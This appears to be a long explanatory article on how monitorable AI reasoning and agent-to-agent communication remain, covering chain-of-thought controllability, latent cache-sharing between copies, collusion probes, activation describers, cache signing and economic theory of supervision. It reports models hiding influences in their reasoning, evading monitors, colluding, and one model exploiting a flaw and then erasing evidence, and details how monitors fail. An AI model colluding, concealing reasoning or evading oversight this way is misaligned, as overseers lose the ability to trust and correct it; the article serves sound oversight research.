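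The monitor usually did worse with Astra's chains of thought than with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less. Astra often left out the evidence the monitor needed and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it persisted in a few tests. In one of them, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to medical questions. Astra's reasoning was readable, but it hid this influence by giving a justification that appeared unrelated to the patient's opinion.

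A monitor given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But a monitor given everything, which is the kind OpenAI uses for Astra in deployment, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. A high score is a bad sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide things from a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had found low scores across the leading models. Six months later, the system card gave these results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

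| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, but the question was trivia it could probably recall without reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, although the model could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

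The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar change in its tests of unreleased models. On December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In its May 2026 assessment, the institute had warned that newer methods of oversight were not ready to make up for any loss of the current ones. The experts it interviewed for that assessment disagreed about whether models that reason in internal states would replace those that reason in text.

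According to a Chinese news report on these tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In simulations, some recent models were also more likely than earlier models to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

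The jump from 6 to 40 minutes is close to the sixfold increase we would expect from doubling the layers, based on the open-model experiments. This might be a coincidence. Those experiments did not test loops, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, so outsiders don't know how much deeper Astra is than the models just before it.

These measurements all concern one model working alone on a task. OpenAI does have a test in which a model may come across a message board containing instructions from other agents. The model passes if it finds the board but doesn't follow the unauthorised instructions. This tests how the model responds to messages, not whether a person could understand them.

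### Is the architecture to blame?

In November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study of why chains of thought are becoming less useful to monitors. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how four factors affected controllability and the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. The factors were the initial training on large amounts of text, the architecture, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good results) and training on text that other models wrote.

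Models that predicted text better before further training were better at reasoning without writing. Wang and colleagues measured prediction by perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and text from other models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

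OpenAI's defence of Astra's architecture is narrower than it first appears. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability. It does not say the same about the rise in unwritten reasoning, which the November study links to some architectural changes, and it reports that the two rises were correlated. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks greater depth could be a significant part of it.

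Even if Redwood is right, abandoning loops would probably only slow the decline. Developers lower perplexity whenever they train a better base model, and they are unlikely to stop. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI says it will not let this ability decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It promised to explain its approach later.

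### What Redwood asks companies to disclose

Redwood Research published its disclosure proposal on September 10, 2026, a week after Astra's release. Under the proposal, companies would report regularly on how deep their models are and how their agents communicate, publish evidence on how well people can monitor them, and adopt a written policy on designs that would allow more hidden reasoning. Ideally, the policy would also list the features of a design or its training that could make communication between agents opaque.

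The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only inside the company. Covering internal prototypes matters for swarms because a company could connect its own research agents through shared caches long before it sold such a system. Outside evaluators would check the reports without needing to see the designs. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to tell them if a report was false.

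Redwood also wants outside experts to see the full results of the companies' monitorability tests and to run their own, perhaps every six months. Companies could check whether a new method improves unwritten reasoning more than expected from the model's overall progress. This would distinguish methods that mainly help a model reason without text from those that improve all its abilities.

No company appears to have adopted the whole proposal. OpenAI has published some of the evidence it asks for, in the system card and the November study, and let the UK AI Security Institute test Astra. Pachocki also disclosed information about depth with his factor of two, but outsiders have not verified that figure, and GPT-4's design is secret. Redwood wants companies to compare their models with an open one, whose depth anyone can calculate.

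The proposal is least developed on communication between copies. Redwood wants companies to test whether their models can exchange messages that are hard to monitor, but its detailed sketch of such tests covers chains of thought and actions. Its simplest request is probably the most useful here: companies could say whether their agents receive parts of one another's KV caches.

### Which way the incentives point

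Cost is the main reason to let models reason without writing out their steps. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, at a time when business customers are complaining about their AI bills. The savings may be smaller at the largest scale. Based on research on the largest openly described looped model, one commenter on the forum post estimates that looping makes computation about 30 percent faster. Hidden reasoning also makes a model harder for competitors to copy, because they cannot train their own models on steps they never see.

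Latent communication between copies is attractive mainly for its speed, since research prototypes improve speed much more than accuracy. A developer that mainly wants better answers therefore has little reason to switch yet, though the reason is stronger if it pays for thousands of agents to read each other's long reports.

Text has practical advantages that don't depend on concern for safety. Engineers can read it when something goes wrong. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened in the Hugging Face attack. Text also works between models from different companies, whereas a model needs a trained translator to use another model's cache. Agents that deal with customers, suppliers or other companies' software will therefore probably keep using text to do so.

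When one company runs a swarm of copies of the same model, the need for compatibility doesn't keep their communication readable. The copies can share internal states without translation, and no customer needs to read their messages. Latent communication would be easiest to introduce in such a swarm, and outsiders would be least likely to notice it there.

In that setting, companies hold back mostly because they themselves rely on reading what their agents write. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has monitored all of Astra's work that uses tools this way, both inside the company and for customers, which it says takes significant computing power. If its agents began to exchange caches, those monitors would have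 less evidence of why each agent acted as it did. OpenAI would have to accept that loss or find another way to read the messages, while the savings from faster communication would begin at once.

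## Can an overseer read messages made of internal states?

An overseer with access to the models' internals can learn something from messages made of hidden states or KV caches, but cannot yet read them as a person reads text. Researchers have built tools that look for collusion, describe hidden states in English, limit what a cache reveals, and check whether anyone has altered it. The checks for alteration are the most reliable, because software can detect a change without anyone knowing what the cache means. The tools that deal with meaning make many more mistakes. Researchers have tested most of them on small open models told or trained to misbehave.

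### Are the agents colluding?

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a pattern in a model's hidden states. To build one for collusion, researchers record hidden states from colluding and honest agents and find the direction *d* that best separates the two groups. An agent with hidden state *z* gets the score *z* · *d*, and a high score means its state resembles a colluder's.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) combine these scores across a group. The simplest method takes the highest score. Another, for groups of four, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, to pick out a pair that scores well above the other two agents. They also measure how similar the agents' hidden states are, since sending and decoding a secret signal may change how agents process the same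 conversation.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions from their own benchmark, NARCBench. Four agents discuss a choice and vote, and in half the runs some agents have first agreed in private to push the group towards a particular option. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on tasks such as code review and stock trading, and on a game of blackjack. In the blackjack game, one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code the two invented beforehand.

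The usual score for such detectors is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run ranks above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On blackjack, the best method for each of four open models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Reading the table talk was much less useful. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour, flagged every game, honest or not.

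The probes did worse on the other tasks. The best method caught only 38 percent of colluding runs at a threshold that flags 1 percent of honest ones. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 groups, of which 100 collude. The detector would catch 38 of those and flag about 1,000 honest groups, so fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real. The blackjack result is also less certain than it looks, because only 20 of the games were honest. A detector that raised no false alarms in 20 honest games could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 14 percent.

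These agents all wrote to each other in text, and the probes measured the hidden states behind it. A company could use the same method on copies that exchange caches, but would need to test whether the probes still work on them.

### Detecting an instruction or a decision

In NARCBench, every colluder is instructed to collude and no honest agent is, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction plus a note saying they had decided to refuse. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method failed to separate the refusers from the colluders, scoring 0.46.

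Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe on refusers too, and it perfectly separated them from colluders. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages and ran the agents' public messages through the model again, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In a code-review task and with two other models, the score fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The probe had relied mainly on the instruction, although part of the fall may have come from the edited inputs, which were unlike anything in its training data.

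To isolate the decision, the researchers gave every agent the same prompt and let each choose whether to join the scheme. A probe trained on those choices scored 0.98 on new scenarios. It still scored 0.73 at separating colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instruction, so hidden states contain some trace of the decision. The probe was weak as an alarm because it caught only 45 percent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and more training examples did not help.

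At the payment company, a probe like this might detect that someone had slipped an instruction to skip tests into copy A's context, but it would be less likely to detect that A had decided on its own to skip one.

For copies, the most important risk is a bad goal in their shared weights. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents to push the option that the evidence did not support, without instructing them to in any prompt. These agents voted for it 96 percent of the time. A probe whose only training examples of collusion came from instructed agents separated them almost perfectly from honestly trained agents (AUROC 0.995). But its alarm threshold no longer worked well, flagging every group that contained such agents and also 21 to 28 percent of the groups that did not.

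In that experiment, only some members of each group had the altered weights, whereas in a swarm of identical copies, all of them would. A method for spotting a few agents that differ from the rest might then fail, because every copy would have a similar score.

Collusion that nobody planted is even harder to detect. Rose and colleagues set two agents to approve or reject each other's work, but a fault in the task stopped the agents from sending enough information to check the work. They counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Their five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73 on these rounds, and they don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. Mohsin and Rahman tried their own probe on runs from the earlier study that introduced this task, and it scored 0.50. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89 because the agents colluded openly in their messages.

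Agents may also try to avoid detection. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the monitor and instructed the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87 to 55 percent. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Those agents were only following a prompt, and nobody knows how well the probe would detect agents that had been rewarded during training for evading it.

### Did the message change what the receiver did?

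Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, monitor the latent messages themselves. In their simulated auction, one bidder sends another a hidden state, and the receiver then chooses a bid. In the collusive runs, the researchers replace the message with a fixed list of numbers designed to make low bids more likely. They also tell the receiver to work out the message's strategic intent.

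The monitor checks how far a message differs from ordinary ones and whether it activates internal features that ordinary messages rarely do. It also compares the receiver's likely bids with those from a matching run in which the message was blocked or replaced. If *p* is the probability of each bid with the message and *q* the probability without it, the message's influence is

max(0, average bid under *q* − average bid under *p*) + 5*D*(*p*‖*q*).

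The first part of the score measures how much the message lowers the bid. The second uses relative entropy, which Cachin applied to hidden text, to detect any other change. Suppose the receiver would bid 10 or 20 with equal probability without the message, but bids 10 with 90 percent probability after receiving it. The average bid falls from 15 to 11, which adds 4 to the score, and the change in probabilities adds about 1.8.

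The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when both bidders ran the same model and 0.854 when they ran different ones. These averages include collusion in plain text, so they do not measure how well the monitor detects latent collusion alone. In a separate test of only latent collusion, with up to 100 bidders, the comparison with a matching run separated the two kinds of message perfectly. The check for unusual messages scored 0.5, no better than chance, in the smallest auctions and at most 0.67 in the largest.

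Most of the useful evidence therefore came from seeing what the receiver did without the message, similar to how Cheng and colleagues swapped caches to test whether latent messages carry information. An overseer can use this method without understanding the message, but must be able to intercept it, run the receiver again, and know which actions count as harmful.

The payment company could run copy D's review with and without a cache from A. If D approves the code only when it has the cache, the cache affected the decision. But the comparison doesn't show whether A gave D a good reason to approve or a bad one. To find out, the engineer would need to know what the cache means.

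### Putting hidden states into words

One way to read a model's internal states is to train a second model to explain them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The engineer could ask such a model whether A's hidden states represent a particular function as unsafe.

These answers are hard to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that they are often vague or made up. An oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text from the hidden state and answer from that. For example, it might reconstruct A's code and infer from it that the function is unsafe, in which case its answer would not show what A had concluded.

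A newer method, which Anthropic announced in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), has a built-in test. One model, the describer, turns a hidden state *h* into an English description. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces its best guess *ĥ* at the original numbers. Developers train the two together to reduce

|*h* − *ĥ*|²,

the squared distance between the original and the guess. If the description leaves out something important, the guess should be worse.

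This formula doesn't require good English. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training therefore starts with Claude's summaries of the text before each hidden state. A penalty then keeps the describer close to their style.

Unlike the other tools here, this method is one Anthropic already uses to examine its own models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a security flaw and then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions of its hidden states, the model did this to avoid detection. Researchers also found that Claude Opus 4.8, during training, appeared to reason about a grader that neither its prompt nor its output mentioned.

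*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with access to these descriptions beat the comparison methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The agents could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

### How can anyone check the description?

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a truthful description. The describer and reconstructor could develop a code in which "a remark about a ledger" stands for a skipped test. The reconstructor would then recover the right numbers while the engineer read a harmless sentence. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs trained together consistently developed such codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right answers. Two obvious changes to the training did not prevent this. The paper proposes training the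 inspected model so that chosen facts are easy to read from its hidden states, but only the model's developer can do that training.

Bazzani and Mossing therefore tested descriptions against facts they could check. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the runs in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its hidden states as it invented the result mentioned "mock license records" or fake audit results. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of an essay's author or the period of a book. Under almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately when given descriptions of its own hidden states than when given the text.

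The method was less useful for explaining why a model gave a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done if its input had been different. An overseer can find that out directly by rerunning the model without the mark, just as it can rerun the receiver in the auction.

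Descriptions also often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because a vague statement is hard to prove false.

The method also takes a lot of compute. If each description takes 100 tokens, describing a hidden state for every token that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote would take 13 trillion tokens. Averaging the hidden states of 64 tokens at a time would reduce this to about 200 billion, still more than the agents wrote. Averaging helps reveal something that lasts for many tokens, such as an invented report, but can hide something that appears at only one token.

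A developer may be able to keep using the same describer after some updates to a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused describers on lightly fine-tuned versions of the models they were made for. The reconstructions became noticeably worse only for the largest model. The descriptions could also reveal what the fine-tuning was for, though other methods of comparing models were better at detecting misalignment.

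All this work describes what happens inside one model, and much less exists on messages between agents. *LatentLens* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to interpret latent reasoning also concerned reasoning within a single model. *HyLaT* (2026) found that the latent messages its agents exchanged cluster by subject. An overseer might learn that a message concerns medicine or mathematics, but not the message's content.

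Describers might transfer fairly easily to the caches of a copy that has read and written ordinary text, because each key and value comes from a hidden state that the overseer could record and describe. Latent thoughts, such as those in LatentMAS, are harder to describe, because a describer's training on ordinary text may not have included states like them.

### Does a cache give away private information?

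A cache can also reveal too much to the agent that receives it. Cheng and colleagues mention a proposed medical system in which hospitals' agents don't share patient records but send each other compact caches, which might contain parts of those records.

Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, treat a cache as unsafe if another model can learn to reconstruct the sender's private input *s* from it. They compare how uncertain that model is about *s* with and without the observed messages *M*:

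leakage = average of [−log *p*(*s*)] − average of [−log *p*(*s* | *M*)].

With logarithms to base 2, leakage is measured in bits. If specifying a patient's diagnosis takes 20 bits before seeing the cache and 5 after, the cache has leaked 15 bits. LCGuard uses a filter to alter each cache before sending it. The filter is trained to keep the cache useful for the task while making the private input harder to reconstruct.

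In a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents, attempts to extract private information succeeded 87 percent of the time with ordinary caches and 22 percent with LCGuard. The task score barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71, and a measure of helpfulness fell from 0.78 to 0.71. On a second benchmark, successful extractions fell from 88 to 26 percent. As with rewording text, these figures cover only the attacks the researchers tried, and a stronger attack might recover more.

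The 87 percent figure is partly good news for an overseer. If an attacker can recover private inputs from an ordinary cache, an overseer could train a similar model to look for particular things, such as a report of a skipped test. But LCGuard could make this harder for the overseer as well as the attacker. A company using LCGuard would have to keep the original caches, or at least exempt from the filter whatever its monitors need to find.

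### Was the cache altered on the way?

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) study agents that each hold part of the evidence for a question. Every agent sends a coordinator a short written statement and its full cache. Coordinators that received caches answered 22 of 65 questions correctly, while a similar text-only system answered 15. Chance could explain the difference, though caches also did better in larger tests.

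A verifier that checked the written statements did not detect altered caches, because the text accompanying them had not changed. An overseer who reads only that text could miss the alterations too. Filters that rejected caches with unusually large numbers caught crude changes but missed ones designed to keep the numbers at a normal size. One of the missed changes cut the share of correct answers from 32 to 8 percent.

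Signing the caches worked much better. Brito and Baquero use a secret key to create a code that depends on the sender, the session, the written statement and the exact contents of the cache. If any of these changes in transit, the code no longer matches. The system accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. On a set of 100 questions, altered caches had reduced the number of correct answers from 47 to 16. Rejecting them and using the written statements instead raised the number to 46.

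Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, build the check into the cache. The sender makes tiny changes to the cache's numbers in a pattern set by a secret key, and someone with the key can test whether the pattern is intact. The test detected the pattern in all 1,500 watermarked transfers, with no false positives. In a separate tampering test on a 36-layer model, KVMARK identified all 17 altered layers and flagged none of the other 19. Accuracy on school mathematics was 92.4 percent with the watermark and 92.0 percent without it.

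Both methods have trouble with a faulty sender, and neither can detect an agent that is simply wrong. Under Brito and Baquero's scheme, an agent that produces a misleading cache can still sign it correctly. KVMARK gives each agent its own key, so a compromised agent can mark its own corrupted cache. Beheshti and Xu say that checking earlier agents' marks later in the chain only partly solves this.

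The payment company has more reason to worry about A's judgement than about someone altering its caches in transit. Signing the caches would still be useful, because it could show that the cache in the engineer's records is the one D received. If it isn't, the engineer can't use a description of it to learn what D received.

### Do internal states reveal more than text?

Some people might reply that unreadable messages don't necessarily make oversight worse. Text leaves things out, while a cache covers everything the sender has read as well as what it wrote, so an overseer with full access might learn more from the cache.

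There is evidence for part of this reply. In 57 percent of the collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committee task, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. The best reader they could build for the agents' public positions caught none of these attempts. A probe caught 77 percent, but mostly by detecting the instruction. The Claude Mythos Preview audit is stronger evidence because the descriptions suggested a motive for the clean-up.

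But an overseer with this much access can also inspect hidden states when copies exchange text, so switching to caches removes the text without adding any access to the sender. The text is useful because the engineer can compare it with a description of the hidden states. If A writes that it ran the security test and the description contradicts this, one of them is wrong and the engineer knows to investigate. Text also limits what D receives. If A leaves a plan out of its message, D doesn't receive it, but a cache might include it.

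Some of the information that hidden states seem to reveal is also in the text, where a more capable model can find it. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B at identifying authors' native languages and the periods of books from the text alone. A stronger monitor might therefore get some of the same benefit without access to hidden states.

The reply also applies only to overseers who have full access. The table shows what each tool needs.

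| Tool | What it can show | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion probes (Rose and colleagues; Mohsin and Rahman) | That an agent's state resembles a colluder's | Every agent's hidden states, and examples of collusion for training |
| Message comparison (Kaur and colleagues) | That a message changed the receiver's actions | The messages, and the ability to block them and rerun the receiver |
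| Natural language autoencoders (Bazzani and Mossing) | What a hidden state may represent | Hidden states, and a describer trained for that model |
| LCGuard (Asif and colleagues) | How much private input known attacks can recover | The caches before sending, and private inputs for training |
| Signed caches (Brito and Baquero) | That nobody changed a cache after signing | The cache, its signature and the secret key |
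| KVMARK (Beheshti and Xu) | That a cache has changed, and in which layers | The master key and access to every agent's internals |

Developers can access the hidden states of their own models, and anyone can access those of an open model, but customers of a closed model usually cannot. Outside evaluators of a closed model would need the developer's permission, and would also have to trust that the hidden states they received came from the agents they were investigating. A cryptographic signature would not prove this if the developer held the key, because the developer could sign other states instead.

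## Which checks still work if copies can share everything at once?

If copies could share everything at once, a company could still test their results, limit their actions and require a person's approval for important steps. Having copies review each other's work would add little, and giving them different information would add nothing. Review by differently trained models and good records would still help, though less. Oversight would be weakest for work whose results are hard to check, such as a judgement that a new AI system is safe.

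### One agent with many hands

This section assumes the worst case, in which every copy can immediately use whatever any other copy has read, computed or decided, and no overseer can read what passes between them. Copies in current systems share far less than this, because large caches take time to move and a model can use only so much information at once. But a check that works under this assumption should also work when copies share less.

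The copies may still be honest, but the payment company can't count on one of them to reveal what another conceals, so it has to treat all four as one agent. Questioning C and D separately about A's work to see whether their accounts differ would be pointless, because each would know what the other had said.

The loss is limited for honest mistakes, because two reviewers that always miss the same faults still catch the rest. But if A hides the skipped test and the others go along with it, C and D won't catch anything A tries to hide, and approval from any number of additional copies would be no better evidence than A's own word.

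### Why a supervisor can be worthless

Economists have studied a similar problem among people since the 1980s. The standard model comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985). An owner (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) to make parts and a supervisor to inspect a sample of them. The owner can see that the parts have arrived but not how good they are. If the supervisor and worker can't make secret deals, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, so the owner can base the worker's pay on the supervisor's reports.

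Now suppose the worker and supervisor can make a secret deal. The owner deducts $20 from the worker's pay for each faulty part, and the supervisor finds ten. To avoid losing $200, the worker pays the supervisor $100 to report none, and each is $100 better off. Changing the pay scheme doesn't help, because the pair will always send the report that earns them the most in total, whether the parts are good or bad. The owner therefore learns nothing from the report and gains nothing by hiring a supervisor.

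The supervisor becomes useful again if the owner can observe something that depends on quality. For example, if customers return faulty parts, the owner can tie the supervisor's pay to the number of returns. The supervisor then has a reason to get the worker to make fewer faulty parts.

Tirole also discusses ways to make secret deals harder, such as keeping working relationships short, using outside auditors and running the organisation by impersonal rules. People often trade favours instead of money, so banning payments is not enough. In French workshops, for example, foremen who protected their workers got a calmer shop in return.

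Short relationships would not help with copies that share everything. If the company replaced D with a fresh copy, the new one would immediately know everything the old one knew. Impersonal rules would work better because they leave nobody any discretion. For example, a script could run the security test itself, so that no copy could make an exception.

### Why friction between colluders helps the overseer

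People who collude usually still hide things from each other, which can make their deals fail. Suppose C, a self-interested reviewer, discovers that A skipped the test and offers to keep quiet for a price. C's silence is worth either $20 or $100 to A, with equal probability, and only A knows which. C can make only one offer and will report A if A refuses.

If C asks for $20, A always pays. If C asks for $100, A pays half the time, which gives C $50 on average. C therefore asks for $100. Half the time A refuses, and the company hears about the skipped test. If C knew what its silence was worth to A, it would ask for exactly that amount, and the company would never find out.

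Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, analyse a general version of this problem and find that a supervisor is useful as long as the agent knows something the supervisor doesn't. If the supervisor knows everything the agent knows, the two are "de facto merged" and supervision is worthless. A supervisor who knows nothing is also worthless, so the principal does best with one who is partly informed.

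Faure-Grimaud and colleagues assume that colluders can enforce any secret deal, and acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on what collusion can achieve. The assumption may be nearly true for copies that share everything. Copies with the same goals would not need a deal, since none would need a bribe to stay silent.

Martimort and Laffont (1997) point out in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* that earlier theory usually assumed group members could not enforce secret agreements, or that the principal could prevent such agreements at no cost. They worked out which contracts remain possible when members can communicate and collude but still keep some information from each other.

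Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, then studied people whose private information is related, like that of two reviewers reading the same code. If they don't collude, the principal can check their reports against each other, and even a weak relationship lets the principal get truthful reports cheaply. Collusion undermines this check because they can agree on what to report.

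The principal does better again when the two people's information is almost identical. Laffont and Martimort (1998) explain in a draft of the paper that honest reports would then rarely differ, so the principal loses little by threatening to cancel the project whenever they do. The threat breaks up the secret agreement, but only because each colluder still has some private information. If reviewers C and D shared everything, they would never have to disagree, so the company could not use the same threat against them.

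A principal can also try to create friction. *Making corruption harder*, by Ortner and Chassang, considers an agent who can bribe a monitor to destroy evidence. Randomising the monitor's incentives can help the principal, because the agent no longer knows how large a bribe the monitor would accept. But if A and C shared everything, A would know C's incentives.

### Checking results without trusting the copies

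Many results are much easier to check than to produce. It takes a lot of work to find by hand that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287,

but anyone can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, a proof checker is a program that goes through a formal proof one step at a time and accepts only steps that follow from fixed rules. It makes no difference whether one person or 10,000 copies found the proof, or what the copies told each other along the way.

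Someone still has to make sure the proof is about the right thing. The payment company could require proof that its code always rounds refunds according to the written rules. This would expose A's rounding error, which C and D missed. But if the rules themselves were wrong, the checker would still accept code that followed them.

For most software, a full proof is too expensive, so companies rely on tests. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of inputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss it is

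(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the rounding error affects one refund in 10,000, a thousand random tests would miss it about 90 percent of the time, and 30,000 tests would miss it about 5 percent of the time.

The formula works only if the copies do not know in advance which inputs the company will test. Once one copy has seen a test, all of them have, so the company needs to draw new inputs each time. Even then, random tests are poor at finding deliberate sabotage. If A made the code fail for one of a trillion possible account numbers, 30,000 random tests would have about 3 chances in 100 million of finding the failure.

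A company can also measure outcomes directly. The payment company's bank keeps its own record of every refund it pays, and the company can compare those payments with what it owed. This comparison would reveal the rounding error whatever the four copies said about it, though only after some customers had received the wrong amount. The bank's record serves the same purpose as the returned parts in Tirole's example.

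### Work that nobody can check cheaply

Some results have no easy test. The payment company can confirm that its code resists every known attack, but it can't easily confirm that the code has no undiscovered flaws. Advice about which products to develop over the next ten years may take ten years to check. A company that asks its copies whether their successor is safe to release faces both problems, because failures may be rare and may appear only after release.

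Long investigations are another example. Wijk and colleagues could check only part of their AI agents' analysis of the July attack. Spot checks help somewhat. If 5 percent of a report's claims are false, checking 60 at random will find at least one false claim about 95 percent of the time.

But spot checks cover only what the report contains. They might not have revealed the falsified records that the investigators missed in their early search for deception. For work like this, the overseer has to rely partly on whoever did it. A company can reduce the risk by breaking the work into parts it can test, or by not acting on the results until other evidence supports them.

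### Limiting what the copies can do

Limits on permissions, computing power and spending still work as long as something outside the copies' control enforces them, because they don't require anyone to understand the copies' messages. In both 2026 incidents, blocking the agents' unauthorised writes would have closed the channels, whatever language the agents used.

A company that limits what each copy can do also needs a limit on the total across all copies. Suppose each copy can issue up to $500 in refunds a day without approval. Four copies can then issue $2,000 a day, and 10,000 copies can issue $5 million. Copies that share everything could act as a single agent and split a large payment into thousands of small ones that don't need approval.

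Copies that share information can also combine their permissions. Suppose copy A can read customers' card numbers but cannot send anything outside the company, while copy B can email suppliers but cannot open the customer records. Each copy's permissions look safe on their own, but if A shares the card numbers with B, B can email them to a supplier. The company has to assess the permissions as if a single copy held all of them.

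The company can limit the damage from faults it has not found, for example by releasing the new payment code to 1 percent of customers for the first week. If the rounding error affects all customers equally, this prevents about 99 percent of the harm that a full release would cause that week. It gives less protection against deliberate sabotage, because A could write the code to behave correctly until the release was complete.

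### Asking a person to approve important steps

How well human approval works depends on how many decisions a person has to make and what evidence they have. An engineer who spends ten minutes on each decision can make 48 in an eight-hour day. If the copies propose 480 steps a day, the engineer has one minute for each, and approval may become a formality. The company therefore has to reserve approval for steps that could do serious damage or would be hard to reverse.

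The engineer also needs a description of each step from a source other than the copies. If A writes a misleading summary, C and D can back it up with consistent explanations. Ordinary software can show which lines of code have changed and run the new version on a copy of last month's payment data. The engineer can then see which customers would have received a different amount and ask why.

Requiring a person's approval works well for payments because their effects are easy to list. It is harder when the effects depend on what other people do, as with a change in the company's prices. It also fails if the copies can reach a harmful result through many small steps that need no approval. A waiting period before a change takes effect would give other checks more time to catch a problem the approver missed.

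### Reviewers from outside the group

A reviewer from a differently trained model would need a translator to use the copies' caches, so it would not automatically join the shared pool. The company could replace D with such a model and give it the code and tests without A's explanation. The new reviewer might still miss the same faults as the copies, since different models' errors are correlated, and it could collude with them through text.

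Who chooses the reviewer also matters. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, study cases where either colluder can threaten to hurt the other with its report to the principal. If the agent has more bargaining power than the supervisor, the supervisor can only "rubber-stamp" what the agent wants, and hiring a supervisor is worthless. Letting agents choose their own supervisors tends to give them that power.

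Mookherjee and Tsumagari describe two reforms that support this. In an Indian experiment in 2009–10, one group of firms had pollution auditors assigned to them at random instead of choosing their own. The assigned auditors reported more pollution, and the firms then polluted less, which the researchers confirmed with their own measurements.

In Italy, a 2011 reform replaced auditors chosen by local mayors with randomly assigned ones. Towns collected more property tax, ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The effects were larger in places with a higher risk of corruption.

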